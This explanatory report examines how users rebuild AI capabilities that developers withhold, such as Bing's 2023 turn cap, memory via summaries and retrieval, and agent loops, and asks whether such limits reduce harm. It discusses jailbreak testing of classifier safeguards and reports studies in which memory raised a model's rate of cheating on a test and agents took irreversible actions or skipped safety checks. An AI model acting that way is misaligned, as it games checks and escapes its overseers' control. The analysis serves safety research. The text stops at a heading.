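# How user communities rebuild capabilities that AI developers withhold, and what that means for product limits as safety measures

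## What developers withhold and where the limits sit

AI developers often withhold features or models from users. A developer may stop conversations at a set length, leave out lasting memory, let the model act only when a user sends it a message, or withdraw a version whose personality it no longer wants to offer. For example, Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In many cases, users have rebuilt what the developer withheld, using public software, shared instructions and other companies' models.

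A deployment limit is a restriction a developer places on what a released model can do for its users. A workaround is any way users regain the withheld capability. Whether a limit still reduces harm once workarounds exist depends a good deal on where the developer put it.

### Models, context windows, APIs and scaffolds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to continue a text. Training fixes the weights, and after that the model stores no record of its conversations. Each time it runs, it has only its weights and the text that the surrounding software passes to it. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers, but developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone can download and run a copy.

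The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026), a guide from a seller of ChatGPT add-ons, explains that the oldest messages in a long chat usually drop out of what the model receives, though the user still sees them on the screen. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Pricing*, system instructions, stored memories and the model's own reasoning also take up space in the window, which left room for about 12 pages of a user's text in the free plan's 27,000 tokens in June 2026.

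An API is a programming interface that lets outside software call a developer's model without a chat page. The software sends text and receives text back, and the customer pays by the token.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, loops or instructions. ChatGPT is a model inside OpenAI's scaffold, and users can build others. They can add external memory and scheduled wake-ups without changing the model's weights. For external memory, the scaffold saves notes to a file and inserts the relevant ones into the context window next time. For scheduled wake-ups, it starts the model on a timer, without a user's message.

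These additions can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings, one that carried the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and one that compressed the history automatically. Mozilla AI, which sells a competing approach to managing such state, recounts the result in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* (2026). Better models also seem to get more out of simple scaffolds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a file-based memory improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as that of an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal scaffold, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. So users may well have to build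 less as models improve.

### Four places for a limit

**The trained model.** Developers train models to refuse some requests and to speak in a certain way. Users of a hosted model cannot edit its weights, so anyone who wants the behavior that training removed has to get it through prompting or find another model. The developer can also replace a hosted model overnight. Users of an open-weight model can train their copy further, and the developer cannot take it back.

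**The serving system** is the software on the developer's servers that receives each request and decides what to do with it. For Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, this system includes classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (the use of one model's answers to train another). When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic's system card (2026), a document of safety disclosures, describes the pair as "two configurations". Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

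A scaffold on the user's computer does not remove a limit of this kind, because its requests still pass through Anthropic's servers. The user needs either permission, which organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for, or a different company's model. Anthropic can withdraw the permission, and a government can force it to. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order on June 12, 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, and the company shut the models off for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later.

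**The app** determines the length of the context window, the memory settings, the menu of models and the timers. In June 2026, OpenAI's free plan had limited memory and no scheduled tasks. The app also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's first message. Developers can change this prompt quickly. Lawfare has noted that Anthropic publishes its prompts while other labs keep theirs private. To regain what an app leaves out, a user typically needs an API account and a scaffold, possibly written by someone else. The developer can still raise the API's price, retire the model or close the account, but it does not control the scaffold or the notes on the user's own disk, and the user can connect both to another company's model.

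Some limits exist only in the account terms. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users from extracting data automatically, sharing an account, reselling access or using ChatGPT to power third-party services. Users who break these terms don't have to rebuild any capability, since the model can serve a second person on the same password, but they risk losing the account. The terms also steer people who want to attach their own software toward the API, where OpenAI charges by use.

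Product-level limits are those that the app or service around the model enforces, rather than those trained into the model. Scaffolds undo these limits more often than any other kind, although the Fable classifiers show that a limit on the server can be much firmer than one in the app.

### The gap between app and API

Developers often offer the same model through both an app with tight limits and an API with looser ones. The figures below come from AI Toolbox, which took them from OpenAI's published pages in September 2026. Instant models answer immediately, while reasoning models first work through intermediate steps.

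| Access | Price | Window, instant models | Window, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | 27,000 tokens | varies |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus | $8, $20 a month | 54,000 | 256,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro | from $100 a month | 128,000 | 400,000 |
| API (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 family) | per token | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |

A Plus subscriber who asks GPT-5.6 Sol a question therefore gets about a quarter of the window that the same model offers through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* also lists two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, that developers can call directly but users cannot select in an ordinary chat. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it said the API would see "no changes at this time".

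The looser route, the API, has its own obstacles, mainly its price. GPT-6 Astra accepts prompts of up to 922,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At $10 per million input tokens, with a double rate above 272,000, a prompt of that size costs about $16 to $18, depending on whether the double rate covers the whole prompt or only the excess. A month of Plus costs $20. New API customers could not send a prompt that large, since OpenAI limits its lowest paid tier to 500,000 tokens a minute. Plus has tight limits of its own. In September 2026, OpenAI estimated that it covered 5 to 45 Astra messages per five hours in the Work and Codex tools.

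The gap matters because a limit that exists only in the app affects only the people who stay in the app. If OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's memory to prevent some harm, it would still sell the API access people need to restore that memory. Such a limit can still be useful, because most people may never open an API account, and those who do leave a billing record and can still be monitored. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, however users reach them. But the protection then depends on price, effort and monitoring, because the model itself can still do what the app withholds.

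### Disabling and removing: the "Hot Coffee" case

The video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* shows how a company can disable a capability without removing it. When Rockstar Games finished the game in 2004, its programmers had cut a crude sex mini-game from play but left the code on the disc, along with unused nude character images. The Dutch programmer Patrick Wildenborg, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, said a "censor flag" controlled the scene. When the flag was set, the game showed the outside of a house and played suggestive sounds, and clearing it added the explicit scenes to the normal game.

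The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the industry's own rating body, rated the game M, for players 17 and over. At the time, its published rules did not require information about material that players could reach only by altering the code. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc.* (2006) describes what followed. The PC version went on sale on June 7, 2005. On June 9, a programmer outside the company posted a small program, "Hot Coffee", that unlocked the scene, and an update on June 11 added the nude images. Within weeks, PlayStation and Xbox owners could reach the same content, although they needed special software and either a modified console or an extra accessory.

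On July 20 the ESRB (2005) revoked the rating. The board accepted that Rockstar had never meant players to see the scene, but the finished material was on the final discs. Rockstar agreed to offer PC owners a patch that would block the modification, but this only disabled the scene again, and only for owners who chose to install the patch. In September the companies released a new M-rated edition without the content, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). Only the new edition removed the material, and discs people already owned still contained it. The ESRB also began requiring publishers to disclose any pertinent content on the disc, whether or not players could reach it, or remove it.

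Fable 5 is like the first edition of the game in that the capability is present but blocked. Rockstar's customers had the code at home and could work on it undisturbed, whereas Anthropic's customers send requests to a machine they can't access directly. An open-weight release gives users the same kind of access to the model that players had to the game.

Memory fits the comparison badly because the weights contain no hidden store of memories that someone could unlock by changing a setting. The model reads notes as it reads any other text, so a developer could hardly remove its ability to use notes without damaging its ability to read. Developers may be unable to remove functions of this sort completely.

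### Rebuilding a function and overcoming a refusal

Strictly, a jailbreak is a method of getting a model to produce what its safeguards would otherwise block, though people often use the word for anything a developer did not intend. A scaffold that gives a model external memory adds a component the model lacked. It doesn't bypass a safeguard, so it isn't a jailbreak in the strict sense.

Safeguards make jailbreaking difficult, but they don't block memory files. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress toward one in a short test. An outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The serving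 system receives a memory file as ordinary text, so a developer who wanted to block it would have to distinguish unwelcome notes from those that paying customers routinely send.

The boundary is not always clear. Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak covers any "prompt, script, or harness", so a scaffold built to get past a safeguard can count as one. People can also disagree about whether a given request bypasses anything. Anthropic said the technique behind the June order amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which the company described as everyday work for defenders. As Anthropic understood it, the government considered the technique a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder reading, but the dispute shows that the same request can count as ordinary use or as evasion, depending on what one thinks the safeguard was for.

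### Safety, cost, law and commercial advantage

Developers withhold capabilities or access for at least four reasons: safety, law, cost and commercial advantage. All four applied to Fable 5 within its first month. The cybersecurity classifiers were there for safety, and the June order was a legal restriction. The cost problem was a shortage of computing capacity, which led Anthropic to plan to remove the model from its subscription plans on June 23 and charge for use, though the model stayed in the API throughout. To protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, the terms of service forbid customers to build competing AI systems with the model.

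A single limit can serve several of these ends. Anthropic justifies its distillation safeguard by the danger that copied models will circulate without protections. That is a real safety argument, but the safeguard also protects the company's lead over its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return hidden reasoning to developers only in encrypted form. A customer can store it and send it back but cannot use it with another provider. Mozilla AI criticizes this as lock-in, though its article does not establish that lock-in was the purpose.

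Users have trouble telling why a limit exists, and sometimes they cannot see that there is one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable 5 at first passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling the user. The only notice was in a 319-page safety document. After protests, Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible but kept it, citing the ban on building competitors and national security. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, had objected that a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Researchers now know when a request falls back to Opus 4.8, but they may have trouble telling whether the reason was national security or Anthropic's market position.

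Even numerical limits can be hard to establish. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page listed a context window of 16,000 tokens for the free plan, while its pricing page listed 27,000, though the two figures may have measured different things. In an earlier thread on OpenAI's forum, *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT*, a Plus user had found a figure of 32,000 on the website, but support then told them it was 128,000.

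Whether a workaround defeats a limit's purpose depends on why the developer set the limit. If OpenAI kept a context window small to control costs, someone who outgrows it and pays for the API is doing what OpenAI hoped. The same payment defeats the limit if it was meant to keep a vulnerable person from an endless conversation. The two cases look the same to users, and those who suspect a commercial motive have little reason to think that getting around the limit could hurt anyone.

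## Conversation caps and limited memory

### Bing Chat's turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of testers. At first, Microsoft set no limit on conversation length. Within days, testers were publishing long exchanges that had gone wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to "change their attitude". In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it wrote that it loved him and that his spouse didn't love him.

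Microsoft linked the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to match the user's tone, so a persistent user could draw it into a style Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft expected few people to run into the tone problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

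Microsoft announced a cap on February 17 in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*. Users could have 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

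The 1% figure understates how intrusive the cap was. In Prakash (2023), *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that 90% of chats had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% had at least 15 messages, or more than 7 turns even if Microsoft counted Bing's replies as messages, so a 5-turn cap would have cut off at least one chat in ten.

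Testers complained, and Microsoft relaxed the cap four days later. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's promise to "bring back longer chats". Microsoft then raised the limits in steps through the spring.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | no limit | no limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
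| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| By March 2 | 6 | 100 |
| First half of March | 15 | 150 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, Microsoft also added a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what, and it raised the limits as such changes took effect. Microsoft had blamed confusion over who said what for part of the trouble. The cap still had an official safety purpose in April, when Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its responsible-AI measures, listed it under the heading "Limiting conversational drift". Jordi Ribas, Bing's head of engineering and product, announced the June increase, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

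Microsoft first used the cap as a stopgap while it worked on the model, but by September it was keeping a looser version for other reasons. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, wrote in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", and described the cap as more of a way to slow bots and remind users to start a new conversation when they change the subject.

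### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

Bing's long chats were mostly embarrassing, but in August 2025 OpenAI described a more dangerous problem with ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI explains that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT refers a user with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line early in the conversation, but much later it may give a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. Earlier that month, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These are much milder than Bing's cap because users can carry on.

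OpenAI has since reported progress on tests it designed itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave these gains without the starting rates, so they don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

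Researchers outside the company have found that models differ in how soon, if ever, they recognize a user's possible mental health problem. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The messages came from an invented user who drifted from odd experiences into psychotic beliefs, partly about the AI itself. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem. Three Claude models of the 4.5 generation did so between days 3 and 6, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. Recognizing the problem didn't guarantee good advice. Neither GPT-5.1 model ever recommended that the user step away from the chatbot.

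In this experiment, many models responded better as the conversation grew longer, the opposite of what OpenAI had warned about. But the later messages were also more plainly delusional, which gave the models more to recognize, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Each model also had only one conversation, and all fifteen models are now at least a generation old.

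Two other studies address length more directly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested users who pursue the same harmful aim over many turns. Models that responded safely at first did not always do so later, but the study attributes the decline to the users' persistence and does not claim that length alone caused it. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions as conversations grew. One model, Phi-4, became more accurate with length in every condition. Another, Qwen2.5, became less accurate when the conversation contained misleading material. It also said "I don't know" less often, so its errors were more confident.

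Long conversations therefore sometimes weaken a model's safeguards, but developers can reduce the effect through training. The strongest evidence that this happened in a deployed product is OpenAI's admission, which was against the company's interest.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If these users are also unusually likely to talk for hours, a limit could prevent a good deal of harm even if it affects only 1% of chats. Neither company's figures show how many of these users have such long conversations.

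### Carrying a summary into a new session

By March 2, 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft introduced the cap, a Reddit user had posted a way to continue a Bing conversation past it. OnMSFT's *Here's one way to get around Bing Chat's 6 message limit* (2023) describes the method, which required no software or API account. Before the session ended, the user asked Bing to summarize the conversation in fewer than 2,000 characters, then pasted the summary into a new chat to give it what he called "a sort of 'memory' of the old one". In the same message, he told Bing he hoped this broke no rules.

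Pasting a summary of the old conversation into a new one works because the model has only the text that the app passes to it. After a reset, that text contains nothing from the old conversation, and the summary restores part of what was lost.

A summary of 2,000 characters is only about 330 words, and six questions and answers can easily be several times as long. Some details have to go, and the next summary starts from what the last one kept. Suppose that each summary preserves 80% of the details it receives. After five hand-overs, the share of the first session's details that remains is

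0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. Half are gone after just over three hand-overs.

The workaround therefore works less well under a smaller cap. In early March 2023, a user could have 100 turns a day in sessions of up to six. A 100-turn conversation would have needed 17 sessions and 16 hand-overs. If each hand-over kept 80% of the details, about 3% of the opening details would have survived. Under the later 30-turn cap, the same conversation would need four sessions and three hand-overs, and about 51% would survive. Users could still continue a conversation under the stricter cap, but with much less of the earlier detail. Summaries also couldn't get around the daily limit, because they don't add turns.

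Real summaries tend to keep the main subject and drop exact wording, dates and side remarks. Users can add back anything they notice is missing, but mistakes are harder to deal with. If a summary turns a passing remark into a settled fact, later sessions have no original to check it against.

### External memory

A scaffold can avoid this compounding loss by keeping the original text and looking up the relevant parts when needed. This is the common form of external memory, which programmers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

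The scaffold first saves every conversation in full, often on the user's own disk, and splits the text into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model, a small AI model made for this purpose, converts each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages about similar things get similar vectors, even when they share few words. The scaffold stores each vector with its passage.

When the user sends a new message, the embedding model converts that message into a vector too, and the scaffold compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a message with vector *q* and a passage with vector *p*, it is

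$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only direction counts. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With two numbers per text, a message at (3, 4) and a passage at (6, 8) score 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, while the same message and a passage at (4, −3) score 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

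The scaffold then inserts the highest-scoring passages into the context window, ahead of the user's message, and the model answers as if it had just read them. Afterwards, the scaffold adds the new exchange to the store. More sophisticated scaffolds also update existing entries, for instance by replacing an old address when the user gives a new one. To act without being prompted by the user, the model also needs a scheduled wake-up.

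A scaffold might split a 300,000-word archive, about the length of three long novels, into 1,000 passages of 300 words. If it inserts the best 8, the model receives 2,400 words, or about 3,200 tokens, which fits easily into the 27,000 tokens of ChatGPT's free plan in 2026. The whole archive, at about 400,000 tokens, fits into the API's largest windows but would cost about $5 to $8 per message at GPT-6 Astra's rates, compared with about 3 cents for the eight passages. Retrieval therefore remains useful even for people who could afford a very large window.

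The drawback is that the model doesn't receive the other 992 passages, so if the relevant one ranks ninth, the model answers without it.

### How well external memory works

*ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of simple retrieval with more elaborate systems. The paper describes a memory system for AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or romance. ZifaCorp makes the system, and all the authors, including two interns, have ZifaCorp addresses, so the company had an interest in the result. However, the team set its main comparisons in advance and reported the ones its product lost.

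ZifaMem sorts a conversation into session summaries, memories of particular episodes and a profile of the user. To decide which memories to insert, it uses more than similarity:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

A memory's strength depends on factors such as its age and how often the system has used it. The formula can rank an important memory above a more relevant one. For instance, a memory with a similarity of 0.9 but only 0.2 for both strength and importance scores about 0.45, while one with a similarity of 0.4, a strength of 0.8 and an importance of 0.9 scores about 0.70. This may suit a companion that should bring up a bereavement, but it works less well for a precise question about last Tuesday.

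The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on replayed conversations, and another language model graded the answers. The test compared ZifaMem with the complete raw history, an existing memory system called Mem0, and simple retrieval of the five best-matching ten-turn chunks.

| Measure | Raw history | ZifaMem | Mem0 | Simple retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user's preferences on content | 49% | 63% | 64% | 74% |
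| Follows the user's preferences on style | 51% | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Emotional intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 4.26 | 4.46 | 4.14 |

All three memory systems beat the raw history, even though it contained all the information they used. ZifaMem and Mem0 were equivalent on style preferences, the main measure. Simple retrieval clearly beat ZifaMem on both kinds of preference, probably because it preserves the user's exact words. The test of emotional intelligence had only 52 cases, too few to rank the memory systems. On short histories, a hobbyist with a basic scaffold may do as well as a specialized company.

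ZifaMem's benefit varied by model. It raised emotional intelligence scores by an average of 11.4% across four models, but Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2 followed preferences no better with it than with the raw history. In a separate test on Gemini, ZifaMem lowered the score for content preferences by 6 percentage points.

The evidence for external memory is weak for long histories, where users need it most. Fang and colleagues compared ZifaMem with a model that saw only the most recent 32,000 tokens. On histories of about 104,000 tokens, ZifaMem scored 3.55 out of 5 and the model with only recent text scored 3.43, a difference well within the margin of error for 48 questions. ZifaMem did worse on questions about the order and timing of events because its summaries drop such details. An archive of 300,000 words would be about four times as long as anything in this test.

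### Wrong retrieval, stale entries and stored guesses

An AI companion can remember something accurately and still bring it up at the wrong time. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed companion users about such moments. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another was role-playing a life-or-death scene when the character broke off to comfort her about thunder, which she had once said she feared.

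Commercial assistants often skip retrieval and insert the whole list of memories into the prompt, which creates the same problem in another form. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them lists of facts about a user, averaging about ten facts each, and then asking a question. In 200 cases, some of the facts concerned a different part of the user's life from the question, and they distorted the median model's answer 53% of the time. In another 200 cases, the question had an objective answer but the list included the user's beliefs, and the median model's answer conformed to those beliefs 97% of the time. The team had searched for combinations of facts and questions likely to make models fail, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that nearly all current designs share the weakness.

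*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes partitioning stored memories by subject, so that a question about work doesn't bring in health records. It reports that this works alongside existing defenses that rely on prompt instructions.

Memories also go out of date. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOS*, call plain retrieval a "stateless workaround" because it has no way to retire an old entry. A system may find both an old regulation and its replacement and cite them together. Some of the team work for MemTensor, which is building an alternative, but the flaw follows from the method, since cosine similarity measures subject and not age. Personal preferences change faster than regulations. One user interviewed by Guo and colleagues asked for an iced drink, and in the next turn the companion reminded her not to have anything cold.

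The most troublesome memory entries are guesses that a model has recorded as facts. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied AI agents that keep their own notes and found that when an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, it may apply that guidance to subjects the user never mentioned. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative" because later sessions treat a passing exchange as established knowledge. In a related failure, a summary can record the events of a story but omit that they were fictional. In ZifaMem's test, Gemini's ability to tell fiction from reality fell by 10 percentage points when compressed memories replaced the raw history.

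This last failure could matter a lot to people who use external memory for role-play. Keeping the original text helps, because the surrounding passage often makes clear that the user was joking or making something up. But the next set of experiments shows that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Does a rebuilt conversation bring back the original hazard?

Whether a summary hand-over brings back the hazard of a long conversation depends on what caused the hazard. If the problem was the amount of text in the context window, the hand-over largely avoids it. The model receives only 330 words and a few turns, so it has little opportunity to confuse one question with another. Retrieving text from an archive can also keep the context short. But if the problem was a false belief or an unhealthy tone that had built up over weeks, the summary may carry it into the new session.

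Several experiments indicate that memory of one session can cause harm in a later one. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared agents with and without memories of earlier, harmless sessions. The notes that served as memory tended to overgeneralize what the user had said. Agents with these notes took irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without asking, and some skipped safety checks. In a programming test that agents could pass only by violating their instructions, memory raised the cheating rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74% but hardly changed that of Fable 5. Agents could also overgeneralize from raw transcripts, so a perfect record of the conversation would not remove the problem.

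A stored memory may affect a model more than the same words in the current conversation. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini a user's preference for unsafe programming habits. The preference raised the rate of security flaws in the models' code by 11 to 15 percentage points when it was stored as a memory, compared with 7 to 8 points when it was part of the user's message.

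These experiments cover activities such as coding and simulated everyday tasks, and none follows a person in distress. A direct test would continue one long, troubled conversation in three ways: unbroken, from a summary, and with external memory. None of the studies above made that comparison, so it is still uncertain whether a rebuilt conversation weakens suicide safeguards in the way OpenAI described.

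Starting a new conversation also carries risks. OpenAI found that someone may show signs of harmful intent in one chat and make a related request in another, where it looks innocent. In May 2026, it introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT receives only when a serious risk makes them relevant. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries use the Reddit user's technique for a different purpose, and they suggest that a cap that erases the context can also erase evidence that something is wrong. In the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, only three of the fifteen models had recognized the simulated user's condition by the sixth message, where Bing's early cap would have ended the session.

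Someone who rebuilds memory outside ChatGPT probably loses these notes and the break reminders, since OpenAI describes both as features of ChatGPT. They may also have no limit on conversation length. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed wrote long romances with AI characters through "tavern" tools, community-made chat programs that connect to a model's API. Some of her conversations ran to about 1,000 turns, more than thirty times Bing's highest cap. She reported no harm from their length, but one user's experience can't show whether such conversations are safe.

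The choice of model may matter more than conversation caps or memory limits. Models differed widely on the same 30 messages about delusions, and the same kind of notes that corrupted Opus 4.8 barely affected Fable 5. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated conversations with deluded and distressed users on six models and measured how often a model comforted the user while also confirming a delusion or enabling harm. The two proprietary models did this in fewer than 5% of turns. A user who rebuilds a long conversation on a well-trained model could be safer than a user who stays within a cap on a poorly trained one.

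### Memory and import as official features

Microsoft soon began to offer what the Reddit user had improvised. In May 2023, within three months of introducing a cap that cleared the context, the company announced that Bing would keep a history of past chats, one of the features users had requested most. It was also exploring "bringing context from a previous chat into new conversations".

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now all have long-term memory, and they mostly use a simpler method than the retrieval described above. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the software extracts facts and preferences from conversations, at each turn in ChatGPT and at the end of a session in Claude, and places them as plain text in the system prompt of later conversations, so the user no longer has to write, save or paste anything.

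An official memory feature reaches people who would never install a scaffold, so it can spread the failures of memory much further than the workaround did. It also leaves the developer in control of the stored memory. OpenAI can add safety summaries to ChatGPT's memory, delete a harmful type of entry, or retrain the model to treat old notes with more suspicion, but it can't do the first two to a file on a user's disk. Users who keep their own files can read, correct and delete every entry, and several of the companion users Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted that kind of control.

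Until recently, official memories were hard to move. Li and colleagues complained in 2025 of "memory islands", in which users could not carry work done in ChatGPT over to another company's tool. By October 2026 this had begun to change. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Google and Meta let users import chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of another assistant's memory. Claude's version is essentially the 2023 hand-over, but between companies. The feature is useful to anyone who changes providers, including companion users who want to take a shared history with them.

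The article treats being able to switch chatbots easily as a safety feature in itself, because a ranking of safer chatbots does little for someone who can't leave the one they have. But an import usually moves everything or nothing, and whatever moves falls under the new company's terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory that lets people choose what to move. It runs on the user's own device, flags conversations about subjects such as health, money and location, and produces a file without the parts the user removes. For now, it requires installing the programming language Python, which will put off many of the people it is meant to protect.

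Users can protect their privacy by choosing which memories to move, but this doesn't verify that the memories are true. An imported profile may include an outdated preference or a guess that the first assistant recorded as fact, and the new assistant doesn't have the original conversations to check it against. The profile may also lack the first company's warnings. OpenAI stores its safety summaries separately from ordinary memory and only for a limited time, so a profile moved from ChatGPT to Claude could include a user's delusion but not the note that OpenAI's systems had flagged it.

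## Agents that act without being prompted

An agent is a model inside a scaffold that lets it take one step after another toward a goal, whereas a chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one. Hobbyists published the first popular scaffolds of this kind in spring 2023, more than two years before OpenAI sold a comparable agent to consumers.

### How an agent keeps working

The scaffold is built around a loop, code that adds the model's output to the context and calls the model again. Tools let the output have effects. The scaffold lists the available actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, and the model requests one in a set format. The scaffold then carries out the request and includes the result in the next call. A task list, usually a plain text file, holds the goal so the agent can find it again after the context is cleared. A timer starts the loop when nobody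 has written anything.

OpenClaw, the best-known agent of this type, runs on the user's own computer or server and talks to the user through apps such as WhatsApp. Suppose its owner has put one item on the list: when the landlord emails a date for the repair, add it to the calendar and tell me. One cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The timer fires. The scaffold checks that the agent is idle and that the list has something on it. If the list is empty, the cycle ends without a call to the model.
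2. The scaffold gathers the standing instructions, the list, the recent conversation and any relevant notes from external memory, and sends them to the model.
3. The model requests a search of the inbox. The scaffold runs the search and finds an email proposing Thursday at ten.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with everything so far. The model requests a calendar entry, and the scaffold creates it.
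5. On the third call the model writes a message to the owner and requests no more tools, so the scaffold delivers the message and the loop ends.

If the landlord hasn't written, the model returns a fixed marker that means it has nothing to report. According to *Autonomous Behavior*, a set of notes on OpenClaw's code, the scaffold then removes the marker and deletes the whole exchange from the history, so the owner sees nothing and empty checks don't pile up in the context.

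Running such a loop can be expensive, because the model keeps no record between calls and the scaffold has to send the history again each time. If the first call contains 5,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000, a job of *k* steps uses

$$5{,}000\,k + 1{,}000\cdot\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. Twenty steps use 290,000 tokens, or about $2.90 at GPT-6 Astra's rate. The timer has its own cost. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes does so 48 times a day, and if each check takes one call of 10,000 tokens, the owner pays about $4.80 a day, or $144 a month, before any discount for repeated text.

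### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

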